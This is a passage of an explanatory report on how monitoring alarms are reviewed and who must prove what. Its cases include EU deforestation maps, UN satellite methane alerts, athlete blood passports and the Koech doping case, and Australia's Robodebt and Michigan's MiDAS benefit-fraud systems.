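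Large farms can have a different problem. ICE's *Comparing Forest Maps for EUDR at Farm Level* explains that Brazilian law often requires coffee farms to keep some forest, which usually lies inside the boundary that the farm reports. A simple check for overlap between the farm and mapped forest would then flag the farm for trees that are still standing. The problem seems real, though ICE, an exchange company, has an interest in pointing it out because it sells a service that excludes these areas.

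These differences affect how strong an alarm is as evidence. If the map correctly labels 92% of forest and wrongly labels 9% of other land as forest, a farm's overlap with mapped forest multiplies the odds that it replaced forest by about ten. If the map wrongly labels 63% of agroforests as forest, an overlap there multiplies the odds by only about 1.5. An alarm that is fairly good evidence against a soy farm may therefore be almost useless against a rubber garden.

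### Is a non-binding map harmless?

Producer countries have objected to the EU's approach as well as to its errors. Van Noordwijk and colleagues list concerns about sovereignty, demands for a recognised role and resentment among local authorities who feel excluded. National and EU figures for forest area also differ. The first EU map showed 118 million hectares of forest in Indonesia, compared with about 90 million in the national data that the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) uses.

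Part of the disagreement is over definitions. Many governments count land as forest because a forestry agency controls it, even if people farm there. In Indonesia, for example, between 15% and 20% of oil palms grow inside the official forest zone. These palms may be illegal under Indonesian law even if farmers planted them long before the EU's cut-off date, and correcting the EU map would not change their legal status.

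Bourgoin, Verhegghen and colleagues (2026) report in *Methodology, Accuracy Assessment and Comparison* that the third version is more accurate and that its total forest area closely matches the FAO's. But the total can be right even when the map puts forest in the wrong places. If a map misses a hectare of dry woodland and counts a hectare of shaded coffee as forest, the two errors cancel out in the total, but the coffee farmer is still under suspicion.

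The Commission's main reply is that nobody has to use the map, which the Centre describes as "not mandatory, not exclusive and not legally binding". An importer can use better data, and an overlap does not by itself prove a violation.

In a 2025 European Forest Institute exercise, German and Dutch authorities ran simulated checks on four real coffee shipments from Kenya, Tanzania, Peru and Colombia. If a plot overlapped with the EU map, they expected the importer to explain, without being asked, how it had dealt with the overlap. When a claim came without proof, they said, "we won't do the analysis ourselves but rather just not pass it". The Institute warns that such comments are not official positions, but they suggest that the map will determine which farms need a defence, even though it doesn't decide the outcome.

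The importer can provide that defence or buy elsewhere. A field visit costs about the same for one hectare as for a hundred, so the smallest farms are the most expensive to defend per kilogram of coffee. Lippe fears that large companies will avoid smallholders for this reason, and Fresh Cup also predicts that buyers will avoid areas that the map gets wrong. The rules don't apply yet, so these remain predictions, but the incentive is strong. ICE already uses maps from a private company to issue pass-or-fail badges to traders and buyers. Experts study sharper images on appeal, but a buyer in a hurry may not wait for the result.

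The Commission's reply is therefore correct about the law but doesn't answer the complaint. A farmer can lose a customer even if no authority has used the map against them. A good test after December would be to compare sales from farms that the map flags with sales from similar neighbours that it doesn't. If the flagged farms lose buyers even when they have proof of earlier farming, the map is binding in practice.

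### Better evidence and who pays for it

A farm can clear itself by proving that somebody was farming there before 2021. Van Noordwijk and colleagues list evidence of three kinds:

- physical signs, such as thick trunks, dated photographs, or the absence of fresh stumps and charcoal
- what people say, including neighbours' accounts and local names for the land
- records of what people did, such as land registration, tax payments, permits and old sales records

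Some of this evidence becomes less conclusive over time. A rubber tree takes between 4.5 and 8.5 years to grow thick enough to tap, depending on how intensively the farmer manages it, so any tree tapped before mid-2025 must have been planted before the cut-off. A fast-growing tree tapped in 2027 could have been planted after it, so growers would benefit from collecting dated photographs and records now. The importer or the farmer pays the direct cost, and people without formal land papers will find it hardest to meet the demand for evidence.

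Local reference data could spare many farms from having to prove anything. Gallemore and colleagues suggest starting with a global dataset, adding regional ones for particular crops, and paying smallholders and cooperatives to help build them as a public good. This seems fair, because each farmer's data also improves the map for neighbours, and no single farmer or importer has much reason to pay for that. Fresh Cup describes an open dataset of this kind, with about 100,000 points in Ghana and Vietnam.

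In the European Forest Institute's exercise, Colombia's official forest data produced one deforestation alert among more than 3,000 plots. Peru's data produced several in or near the plots, and the authorities expected the importer to explain them, so using national data doesn't clear every plot. Côte d'Ivoire developed its land-use maps in close coordination with the Joint Research Centre. This helps with trust because an exporting government has a reason to understate its forest area, while the Centre acknowledges that it prefers to err towards overstating it.

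Producer governments do much of this work, with some EU money. Forest Trends' *How the EUDR Is Already Driving Forest Governance Reform* (2026) counts more than 60 government initiatives in at least 25 countries, a figure the Commission cites, and argues that companies can't build the underlying public systems alone. Uganda is mapping nearly a million coffee farmers, according to the European Forest Institute's *Geolocation under the EUDR*. The Commission estimates that its simplifications will cut annual compliance costs by about 75% for companies with duties under the regulation. That estimate doesn't cover what the mapping will cost Ugandan farmers or ministries.

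Even a good map needs official standing. The Indonesian land-use map that revealed the errors had separate classes for agroforests more than a decade ago, but it never became a national standard, largely for institutional reasons.

### Reporting error rates by group

Before an alarm can cost anyone a sale, the monitoring body should publish its error rates by country, crop and farm size. For the EU's forest maps, it could do this in four steps:

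1. For each group, such as shaded coffee on Mexican farms under four hectares, draw a random sample of farms that were already working before 2021. Establish this from visits and records, without using the map under test.
2. Count how many of them the map labels as forest. This gives the group's false-alarm rate.
3. Do the same for land that farmers really did clear after 2020, to find the detection rate.
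4. Publish both rates with their margins of error, and repeat the test for each new version of the map.

The samples needn't be enormous. A sample of 400 farms per group would give a margin of error of about five percentage points either way on a rate of 60%. Fifty groups would take 20,000 farms, slightly fewer than the locations experts examined for the global accuracy test. Visiting farms costs much more than looking at images, but the monitoring body could begin with the crops and countries where existing studies found the worst errors.

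The error rates should then affect what happens to a flagged farm. Where false alarms are rare, it is reasonable to ask the importer for an explanation. Where the map flags more than half of all compliant farms, the monitoring body should pay for a check of each flagged farm, and the farm should be able to keep selling in the meantime. This would let through some products of recent clearing during the checks. The EU would have to decide how much of that it could accept, but it would know the error rates when it did.

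## Reviewing an alarm and hearing the accused: methane alerts and doping tests

Checking an alarm requires someone to investigate it and the monitored party to respond. Two international systems already work this way, with very different powers. The United Nations notifies governments and oil companies of large methane leaks detected by satellite, but it can't make them reply. Anti-doping bodies monitor athletes' blood for suspicious changes, and an athlete who fails to explain one can be banned for four years.

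### From a satellite image to a notice

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) launched its Methane Alert and Response System, or MARS, in 2023. UNEP's *An Eye on Methane 2025* (2025) describes how an image becomes a notice:

1. Satellites that cover wide areas in little detail find places with unusually high methane. Sharper satellites then look for the source.
2. AI models search the images for possible plumes and alert UNEP's analysts. The models learned from thousands of plumes that analysts had labelled by hand.
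3. People check what the models have found.
4. UNEP notifies the official whom the government has named as its contact, and also the company if it belongs to UNEP's reporting partnership for oil and gas.
5. The contact finds out what happened, has the leak repaired if possible and reports back.
6. UNEP publishes the alert, and records whether anyone replied and whether the leak stopped.

AI is useful here mainly because of the volume. Between January and August 2025, the team processed about 224,000 images.

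An alert shows that a lot of methane was in the air at a certain place and time, but not why, or whether anybody broke a rule. Replies to the alerts often supply that information. In the Argentine province of Santa Cruz, gas containing too much carbon dioxide had kept a burner from staying lit. In Libya, strong wind blew out a flare, and the operator relit it after about four hours. Operators in Nigeria investigated two alerts and found that vandals had damaged a wellhead. The satellites detected real leaks in all these cases, but the operator was not always to blame.

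Many alarms also come too late or are too vague to act on. According to the International Energy Agency's *Global Methane Tracker 2026*, MARS has tracked 1,300 very large oil and gas events in the United States since 2022. It classified only about 461 as "actionable", meaning that analysts had identified the source and thought it was probably still leaking.

### What the response rate counts

UNEP counts a reply as a response if it gives detailed information about the event and describes any repair. The contact can therefore respond without fixing anything, and a repair that nobody reports does not count as a response. New Energy World's *More tools launched to get a grip on methane emissions* (2026) explains that the response rate is the number of sources that received a response divided by the number that MARS sent alerts about, over the previous 12 months.

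In late 2024 UNEP announced that only 1% of its methane alerts had received a response. A year later the response rate was 12%, and UNEP had sent more than 3,500 alerts to 33 countries since the alert system's launch. By June 2026 it had sent more than 5,000, but the response rate had risen only to 13%, according to UNEP (2026).

UNEP attributes the jump in the response rate from 1% to 12% partly to its own outreach. Some of the increase may come from a change in counting, because during 2025 UNEP switched from sending a notice for each plume to sending one for each source. If a source produces ten plumes and the operator replies about one, the response rate is 10% counted by plume and 100% counted by source.

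Confirmed repairs are a better measure of success. By November 2026 there were 46 in 13 countries, according to Sustainability Online's *Action to address methane emissions continues to accelerate* (2026). One ended a decades-long leak in Algeria.

### Why most alerts go unanswered

A government or company that doesn't reply may dispute the alert, lack the means to investigate it, or not care.

Open disputes seem to be rare. In the cases UNEP has published, operators usually accept that the plume was real and explain it. One exception was in Neuquén, another Argentine province, where officials inspected a site after an alert and found that the operator had released gas without burning it, contrary to its first account. In Turkmenistan, officials say they repair large leaks within days, but independent analysis shows big plumes continuing, according to The Daily Tribune's *Energy sector methane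 emissions linger near record highs*. UNEP's records give some support to both sides. The state gas company repaired two pipelines on 24 June 2025, two days after satellites detected leaks there, but UNEP had already sent a notice about one of them the previous October.

As with Brazil's forest maps, the lack of disputes doesn't prove that the alerts are accurate. An alert carries no penalty, so a company that thinks one is wrong can ignore it.

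UNEP says that low response rates to its methane alerts point to technical barriers in some countries and a lack of priority in others. Sanctions restrict Iran's access to equipment, for example. But Yemen has no methane detectors and still investigates every alert. Its contact works inside a national oil company, which sends people to the coordinates that UNEP supplies and has temporarily shut down fields when repairs failed. In Kazakhstan, a crew found a leaking valve by looking, listening, smelling and applying soap foam. Investigating a plume can therefore be cheap, although fixing the cause may not be. At one site in Yemen, the company has replaced more than 50 leaking valves and still has many left to replace.

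The United States has ample equipment, and it has named contacts for the federal government, Colorado and New Mexico. Yet its response rate is only 2%, according to *Big Oil's Big Methane is Still a Big Problem* by the campaign group Earthworks, which cites UNEP. The most likely explanation seems to be indifference, and cheap gas probably contributes to it. The IEA estimates that less than 15% of the methane cuts now possible in North America would pay for themselves, compared with almost 70% in Central and South America. Texas, where satellites found some of the largest American leaks, wasn't on UNEP's 2025 list of contacts.

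Argentina, Yemen and Oman answer nearly every alert. Argentina's constitution gives the provinces ownership of their natural resources, so a provincial official who receives an alert has authority over the site. Yemen's contact works for the oil company. In both countries, the person who gets the notice is in a position to get an answer from whoever runs the well. Two countries are too few to prove that this is the reason, but it fits the advice in the IEA's *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System*. The guide recommends giving contacts clear legal power to make operators reply, provide information and carry out repairs. It also proposes deadlines, which are shorter for larger and recurring leaks:

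| Step | Urgent | Fast | Regular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assign an official and classify the alert | 1 day | 2 days | 3 days |
| Notify the operator | 1 day | 2 days | 3 days |
| Operator finds the source, then repairs it or plans to | 10 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| Official verifies the operator's answer | 10 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| Record the event and report to UNEP | 8 days | 16 days | 24 days |
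| Total | 30 days | 60 days | 90 days |

The fourth step matters because operators' accounts can be wrong, as in Neuquén. UNEP can help by checking later satellite images. But satellites miss leaks below about 100 kilograms an hour, so an image showing no methane may mean only that the leak has shrunk.

### How the Athlete Biological Passport works

Athletes can't ignore an alarm, because the rules they compete under let a tribunal ban them. The Athlete Biological Passport is a record of an athlete's blood tests over several years, used to detect the effects of doping, which can last longer than the drug. The World Athletics Disciplinary Tribunal's *Decision of the Disciplinary Tribunal*, in the case of the Kenyan runner Benard Kibet Koech, describes the whole procedure.

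The passport relies mainly on two measurements. Haemoglobin carries oxygen in red blood cells, so more of it helps in endurance sports. Reticulocytes are newly made red cells, and their share of all red cells shows how fast the body is producing blood. The OFF-score combines the two:

OFF-score = 10*H* − 60√*R*,

where *H* is haemoglobin in grams per decilitre and *R* is the percentage of reticulocytes. Suppose an athlete injects a hormone that stimulates red cell production and then stops. The athlete still has the extra red cells, so the body slows its own production. *H* is high, *R* is low, and the score rises.

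A Bayesian model is used to flag unusual values. It starts with limits based on the general population, adjusted for factors such as sex, age and altitude, and then moves them towards the athlete's own results. Suppose, in a simplified example with invented numbers, that athletes' average haemoglobin levels differ around a mean of 15 with a standard deviation of 1, and that each athlete's results vary around their own average with a standard deviation of 0.6. Before the first test, the model's 99% range for healthy results would be 12.0 to 18.0. After ten tests averaging 14.0, the range for the next result would be about 12.4 to 15.7. A result of 16.5 would therefore pass as a first test but raise an alarm as the eleventh.

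A result outside the 99% limits is not a charge. It starts a review under the World Anti-Doping Agency's rules:

1. The model flags the passport.
2. One expert reviews it. The case continues only if the expert thinks doping is the likely cause.
3. Two more experts join the first, and all three have to agree that doping is likely.
4. The experts receive a full file on the samples and review the case again.
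5. If they still agree, the athlete receives the file and can offer an explanation.
6. The same three experts consider the explanation.
7. If they unanimously conclude that doping is "highly likely", the anti-doping body brings a charge.

The athlete can then ask for a hearing before a tribunal, and either side can appeal to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) in Switzerland.

### How many clean athletes the model would flag

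A 99% specificity means a false-alarm rate of 1%. Suppose 10,000 athletes each give one sample, and 200 of them are doping. The model flags 98 of the 9,800 clean athletes. If it catches 40% of the dopers, it flags 80 of them, so more than half of the 178 flagged athletes are clean.

Suppose the experts uphold 80% of the alarms about dopers and 5% of those about clean athletes. They would accuse 64 dopers and about five clean athletes, so 7% of the accused would be innocent. To reduce that share to 1%, the experts could uphold no more than about one in 150 false alarms. They would have to be more accurate than the model on the cases it rates most suspicious.

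Repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely. If each sample has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a clean athlete who gives 23 samples has about a 21% chance (1 − 0.99²³) of at least one. Koech's passport contained 23 valid samples. One from February 2023 had unusually high haemoglobin, but nobody charged him over it. One of the experts, Giuseppe d'Onofrio, later said that an isolated spike without a confirming sequence could not support a finding of doping.

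Looking for a sequence of abnormal results removes many chance findings, but the experts also have to rule out innocent causes of real changes, such as illness or a move to high altitude. The model's limits are based on normal physiological conditions. A sick athlete's results might fall outside them in several consecutive samples, just as a data centre running permitted bulk jobs might trigger its power meter all day.

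### The case against Koech

Koech finished fifth in the 10,000 metres at the Paris Olympics in August 2024. The case turned mainly on three samples from the weeks before, numbers 21 to 23 in the table:

| Sample | Date in 2024 | Haemoglobin (g/dL) | Reticulocytes | OFF-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 June | 15.4 | 1.92% | 70.9 |
| 21 | 26 June | 16.5 | 1.69% | 87.0 |
| 22 | 4 July | 17.2 | 1.03% | 111.1 |
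| 23 | 9 July | 16.2 | 0.91% | 104.8 |
| 24 | 23 July | 15.0 | 1.67% | 72.5 |

In sample 22, haemoglobin was outside the 99.9% limits and the OFF-score was outside the 99.99% limits. The experts thought Koech had probably injected a hormone in June and then stopped, or had received a blood transfusion.

Koech denied doping. His expert, the haematologist Stephen Brandt, accepted that the values were abnormal but attributed them to a combination of iron tablets, altitude and COVID-19. The tribunal heard the case by video in January 2026. It rejected Brandt's explanation.

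The timing did not fit Koech's explanation. Sample 21 was already high, and Koech said he fell ill four days after giving it, so COVID-19 could not explain that result and only iron and altitude were left. But Koech had returned to altitude in late May and finished his iron course around 10 June, when sample 20 showed no rise. The experts also said that iron, when it has an effect, raises the share of reticulocytes, whereas Koech's fell.

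Brandt cited a 2018 study in which some people who could not have been doping went outside the model's limits after taking iron and breathing thin air. This is a good argument against convicting anyone on the model's output alone. But Laura Lewis, who co-wrote the study and was on the expert panel, testified that the changes it found were mild and inconsistent. None of the participants had a profile like Koech's.

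The evidence for COVID-19 was also weak. Koech had not taken a test, although a hospital near his training camp offered them free, and he said he first thought of COVID-19 after learning about the case against him. Brandt conceded that no research showed how a mild infection affects haemoglobin in healthy athletes.

Some of the objections concerned procedure. The experts had discarded four of Koech's 27 samples because of poor storage or late processing, and the tribunal accepted the others. Koech pointed to two negative urine tests, but the experts said he could have injected the hormone between them. He also complained that one of the three experts, Jakob Mørkeberg, did not attend the hearing. The tribunal replied that the experts had given their opinions collectively and that Koech had not identified any point that only Mørkeberg could have answered. This seems a little unfair, since the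 other two experts couldn't say which parts of the reasoning were his.

The tribunal banned Koech for four years, giving "decisive weight" to the experts' reading of the sequence, size and timing of the changes. The sequence and size look convincing, but the timing before the Olympics adds less than the tribunal suggested, because elite runners are often only weeks from an important race. The tribunal accepted one of Koech's points and refused to treat his iron tablets as a sign of doping, because he had medical records for them.

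### Two athletes who beat the charge

Norah Jeruto, the 2022 world steeplechase champion, had also blamed COVID-19. World Athletics took her case to CAS and lost. According to the Koech tribunal's summary of the award, Jeruto had fallen ill at a peak of the pandemic, when tests were not routinely available in Kenya. She had photographs and other evidence that she possessed a medicine then used to treat the disease. CAS accepted that her illness was moderate to serious, and noted that nobody had offered a credible and specific account of how she might have doped. Koech's lawyers relied on her case, but the tribunal found that none of these points applied to him.

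The tennis player Simona Halep was charged over both a positive test for roxadustat, a drug that stimulates red cell production, and irregularities in her biological passport. An independent tribunal banned her for four years in 2023. In March 2024 CAS dismissed the passport charge and cut the ban to nine months for the positive test. The first tribunal had set aside a private blood test that Halep took before an operation in September 2022, but CAS considered it. She had also said publicly that she would not play again that year, which gave her less reason to dope.

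None of the three cases was decided by a flaw in the statistical model. Jeruto and Halep won with facts that changed how their blood results should be read, such as an illness or another test. A right to see the algorithm would probably have helped them less than the right to present their own evidence did. But three cases don't show that the model is always right, and an athlete who can't afford an expert might miss a flaw.

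### Are the experts independent enough?

The same three experts recommend the accusation, judge the athlete's explanation, and may then testify for the anti-doping body. By the time they read the explanation, they have already concluded twice that doping is likely, and accepting it would mean admitting they were wrong. Koech's lawyers argued that the experts had reasoned backwards from the blood values to a story about doping. Halep complained in 2023 that two of the three experts in her case had changed their opinions after learning who she was.

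Hiding the athlete's name helps only at first. In Koech's case, the experts' first opinion identified the passport by a code but mentioned that the athlete had run in Paris. Their second opinion gave his finishing place and time. By then they were reading statements from his wife, roommate and coach, so he could hardly have stayed anonymous.

World Athletics replied that its experts were independent and highly experienced, and regularly advised passport units around the world. Each had first reviewed the passport separately, and their joint opinion had to be unanimous. That opinion also isn't final. At the hearing, Koech's lawyers cross-examined two of the experts, and Brandt debated the science with them in front of the tribunal.

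This is a serious safeguard for athletes who reach a hearing, but three people who write a joint opinion are not three independent checks. Unanimity protects an athlete only if one of the experts is willing to disagree. Having at least one new expert judge the athlete's explanation would be a simple improvement. Anti-doping bodies could also mix in passports from people known to be clean or doped and publish how often the experts judge them correctly, much as Kimpson tested his monitor with known training runs. The results would show whether the experts are accurate enough to remove the model's false alarms.

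### What other monitors could copy

Several features of the two systems would work elsewhere:

- An alarm has no effect on the accused except to start a review. World Athletics suspended Koech only after the experts had considered his explanation, although he then waited seven months for a hearing, partly because his own expert was unavailable.
- The accused sees the data and the reviewers' written reasons before any charge.
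- Reviewers look for innocent explanations and discard unreliable data.
- Experts for both sides question each other's evidence in front of somebody else, who decides.
- A named official with authority over the site receives the alarm and has a deadline for answering it.
- The monitoring body publishes which alarms got an answer, then checks whether the problem has stopped.

The methane system would benefit from the first four if governments began to fine companies over its alerts. The passport system could benefit from the last, because athletes and the public could judge the experts more easily if they knew how many flagged passports the experts had cleared.

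Sport's main advantage is that athletes must accept its rules to compete. Refusing a blood test is itself an offence, and an athlete who misses the hearing can still be banned. A tribunal normally cannot compel a state to appear, and states can leave a treaty that becomes inconvenient. The anti-doping body also has little reason to hide its evidence from the athlete, whereas a government may want to keep its satellite images secret.

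Personal limits would be difficult to copy as well. The passport can draw on data from many athletes when it has little data on a new one, but there are few frontier data centres and even fewer nuclear powers. If a monitor's baseline came from a state's own past, it would also include any cheating already under way when monitoring began.

A state's silence is harder to interpret than an athlete's. The tribunal held it against Koech that he had not taken a free COVID-19 test, since an innocent athlete would have lost nothing by taking one. But a state that refuses inspectors may only be protecting an unrelated military secret. The methane system is therefore the more realistic model for states, at least at first. A treaty could set deadlines like the IEA's, require the names of governments that miss them to be published, and make a missed deadline trigger formal consultations.

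## Deciding who must prove what

A case still needs a result if the accused party ignores an alarm or gives an answer that doesn't settle the matter. The side with the burden of proof must supply the evidence, and it loses if that evidence is insufficient. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence has to be. Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, a standard called the balance of probabilities. Some American laws require "clear and convincing evidence", which has no official percentage but is well above 50%, and criminal courts require even stronger evidence.

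The right standard depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose that punishing an innocent party does harm *L*, letting a violator go does harm *H*, and the probability of a violation is *v*. Punishment then has an expected cost of (1 − *v*)*L* and leniency has an expected cost of *vH*, so punishment does less harm on average only if

*v* > *L* / (*L* + *H*).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If punishing the innocent is nine times worse, it is 90%.

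Who bears the burden of proof can matter as much as the standard of proof, even when the software's accuracy stays the same. Among the 1,000 invented farms, 40 of the 135 alarms were right, or about 30%. If the monitoring body has to prove each case on the balance of probabilities and has only the alarm as evidence, it loses all 135 cases and the 40 violators keep their loans. If each flagged farmer instead has to produce a permit or a dated photograph, and 60% of the compliant ones can, 57 of them clear themselves and the other 38 lose their loans along with the violators.

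A government can shift the burden of proof without deciding to. It may reasonably send people a letter asking them to explain a discrepancy, but some won't reply, and it needs a rule for those cases. If the rule is to treat silence as an admission, the accused bears the burden in practice, even if the law places it on the government.

### Robodebt

Australia pays many benefits every fortnight, and the amount depends on what the person earned that fortnight. But the tax office gets income figures from employers, often as one total for the year. Between 2015 and 2019 the government divided these totals evenly over the period of employment and treated the result as each person's fortnightly income. The scheme became known as Robodebt.

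A student might earn A$26,000 between July and December, then stop work and claim benefits from January. If her employer reports one figure for the whole tax year, averaging gives her A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she truthfully reported no income, and the system treats those reports as false. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

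This happened to Deanna Amato, who worked at a café and began full-time study in February 2012. The Federal Court of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019) gives the calculation that the department made six years later:

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Pay from the café, July 2011 to June 2012 | A$24,811.00 |
| Divided by 366 days | A$67.79 a day |
| Multiplied by 14 | A$949.05 a fortnight |
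| Benefits "overpaid" from March to June 2012 if she had earned that much every fortnight | A$2,924.28 |
| Penalty | A$291.10 |
| Total demanded | A$3,215.38 |
| Overpayment found after asking her employer and bank | A$1.48 |

A human compliance officer handled Amato's case, left her two phone messages and raised the debt 53 minutes after the second. The officer had instructions to treat the average as accurate enough if nobody explained the discrepancy, and not to use the income Amato had reported at the time unless she verified it in a conversation.

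The department had been writing to an address that she left in 2014. She learned of the debt in January 2019, from her accountant, after the government had taken her entire tax refund of A$1,709.87. When she complained, an officer checked the file, noticed that the debt included a fortnight for which she had received no benefits, and reduced it to A$2,504.42, but kept the averaging. The department used its legal power to demand records from her employer and her bank only after she sued. The employer answered in a week and the bank in two. The records showed that the government had overpaid her by A$1.48 in one fortnight and underpaid her by A$486.64 in two others.

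Victoria Legal Aid's *Written Submissions of the Applicant* (2019) argued that the program reversed the burden of proof. Under the Social Security Act, a debt exists "if, and only if" the person was not entitled to the money, so the government had to prove this before demanding repayment. The government conceded that the averaging, the penalty and the seizure of the refund were unlawful, so the court never held a full hearing on the burden. The court stated in its order that there was "no probative material" to support the assumption of even earnings, according to The Canberra Times' *'Irrational': Government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*.

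The government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. It promised refunds and in 2021 settled a class action for A$112 million. A royal commission then uncovered documents suggesting that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was, and the claimants reopened the case. A federal judge, Beach (2026), called the scheme "a fiasco in public administration" in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* and approved a further A$475 million in compensation in June 2026.

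About 125,000 people have registered for a share of the settlement, and The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Most claimants can choose between a fixed payment of up to A$1,750 and an individual assessment. Services Australia expects the fixed payments to go out by March 2027 and the individually assessed payments to start in mid-2028 (*New robodebt class action settlement*, updated October 2026). The administrator will decide disputed facts on the balance of probabilities, a standard the department did not apply when it raised the debts.

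### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake, but the accusation was more serious: fraud. From October 2013 to August 2015, its computer system, MiDAS, searched for fraudulent benefit claims. It also spread earnings evenly over time, which produced many false alarms, according to Midpage's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a summary of one of the resulting lawsuits.

MiDAS sent each suspect a multiple-choice questionnaire that did not explain what had raised the suspicion. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan found that the agency's decision rules "mandated a finding of fraud" when somebody did not respond, although fraud requires intent and silence is very weak evidence of intent. Some answers also led to a finding of fraud. The agency could then stop the person's benefits, impose a penalty of four times the disputed sum, and take wages and tax refunds.

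The system flagged 53,633 cases of fraud. Michigan reviewed some of them and found that 93% were wrong, Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported. About 20,000 people had been victims of decisions made without human backup. The agency also reviewed about 28,000 findings that had involved people to some extent. By May 2017 it had reversed about 47.5% of those it had checked that year, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). An error rate of nearly half is still terrible for accusations of fraud, but human involvement seems to have helped, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways.

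Many of the accused had no real chance to appeal. *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (Open Minds, 2017) reports the state auditor's finding that in 2014 the agency had not given them proper notice, so they missed the deadline. The federal court later found that the forms did not adequately tell people they were accused of fraud. In August 2017 the agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error* (Ferguson, 2023) reports that an appeals court that year sharply criticised the system but ruled that the agency's leaders need not face a jury.

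### Why a lack of appeals proves little

Australia's department defended itself by citing how few appeals had succeeded. SBS News' *One in three robo-debts quashed on appeal* reports that in 2018 a spokeswoman said the debts a tribunal had set aside made up less than 0.1% of completed reviews that had found a debt. But between July 2016 and March 2018, the tribunal decided 416 appeals and set aside 141 debts, or 34%.

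Both figures can be correct. If 141 debts were less than 0.1% of the total, there were more than 141,000 debts, and since only 450 people had appealed, fewer than one debt in 300 had reached the tribunal. The share of debts that a tribunal overturns is

*e* × *a* × *s*,

where *e* is the share of debts that are wrong, *a* is the share of wrong debts that people appeal, and *s* is the share of those appeals that succeed. Suppose that 60% of debts are wrong, people appeal 0.3% of the wrong ones, and half of those appeals succeed. The tribunal then overturns 0.09% of all debts. A program that is wrong most of the time would look almost perfect.

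The 34% figure isn't an error rate, because people who appeal may have unusually strong cases. It could also be too low, because the tribunal accepted averaging in around 114 decisions and the government later conceded that debts based only on averaging were unlawful.

People have good reasons not to appeal a false debt. They may not know about it, or may no longer have payslips from years ago. According to YourLifeChoices, Terry Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member, wrote that the most vulnerable would "simply throw up their hands", assume the agency was right and pay as quickly as they could.

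Even successful appeals did little for anyone else. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, counts 431 tribunal decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned averaging. The tribunal did not publish them, and the department neither challenged them nor mentioned them in later cases. In 2018 someone in the department recommended against a challenge because it would put the method "squarely into the public arena". Australia has since replaced the tribunal with one that must publish decisions containing significant conclusions of law.

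Publication helps only with the cases that people bring. To find out how often it is wrong, a monitoring body must investigate a random sample of uncontested alarms at its own expense. Michigan's review came closest to this, because the state reexamined cases without waiting for the accused to complain.

### A presumption written into law

The United States openly shifts the burden of proof in the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, in force since June 2022. The Act covers goods made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, the region of western China where the authorities have detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other minorities, and goods made by companies on a government list. It presumes that these goods were made with forced labour and bars them from entering the country. According to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act Statistics*, the presumption applies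 unless the agency's head finds clear and convincing evidence that the goods were made without forced labour or that the Act doesn't cover them.

An importer can therefore try to prove either that the workers were free or that the goods have no connection with Xinjiang or a listed company. The second is usually more realistic. For a cotton shirt, it means tracing the cotton from the field through the gin, the spinner and the weaver to the garment factory, with orders, invoices and production records for each stage. According to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Launch of the Forced Labor Portal*, importers have had to submit requests on either ground through the portal since January 2026.

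Congress placed the burden of proof on importers of goods from Xinjiang, but in practice an alarm also places it on importers of goods that only might be from there. Customs officers select shipments using targeting software, the list of banned companies and outside tips. The agency has also bought supply-chain maps from Altana, which uses AI to connect shippers, factories and suppliers in trade records. Customs does not publish its selection rules or say how many detentions start with an AI lead, so outsiders can't calculate how often such leads are wrong.

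The published counts cover what happens afterwards. By early 2026 customs had reviewed more than 18,000 shipments worth about $3.81 billion, or roughly $210,000 each on average, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). Customs stopped about 7,325 shipments in the peak year, which ended in September 2025, and released about 6.5% of them.

Another firm, Holland & Knight (2026), reports 17,651 shipments detained and 10,959 refused entry between October 2024 and April 2026. Those dates are unlikely to be right, because together with the Troutman figure they would mean more than 10,000 detentions in seven months, during a period when detentions "appeared comparatively subdued", according to Morgan Lewis' *Recent Trade Actions by US Government Signal Renewed Focus on Forced Labor* (2026). The totals probably cover most of the time the Act has been in force. If so, customs has refused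 about 62% of the shipments it detained, and the rest have been released or are still pending.

A low release rate is no better evidence of accuracy than a low appeal rate. An importer with a compliant shipment may send it to another country because the paperwork would cost more than the goods are worth. The release statistics also don't distinguish false alarms, where the Act never applied to the goods, from cases where the importer overcame the presumption.

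China denies that there is forced labour in Xinjiang and calls the Act interference in its internal affairs. It also objects that the Act presumes guilt. The Act does, but China has made innocence harder to prove. In 2023 the authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for clients, and imposed sanctions on Kharon, which researches supply chains linked to Xinjiang. In 2025 China put PVH, the owner of Calvin Klein, on its list of "unreliable entities" after accusing it of boycotting Xinjiang cotton. An importer that collects the proof the United States requires, or buys from outside Xinjiang instead, may therefore face penalties in China.

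These obstacles strengthen the case for the presumption, because American officials would find it almost impossible to prove forced labour factory by factory. They also leave an honest factory in Xinjiang with almost no way to clear itself. The Act works more like a regional trade ban than a test of individual factories, and governments that copy it should be open about that.

### Rights to an explanation and a human decision

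The European Union gives people some rights against automated decisions, regardless of who bears the burden of proof. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation may make them if a contract requires it, a law with safeguards allows it, or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand a human review, give their side and contest the decision.

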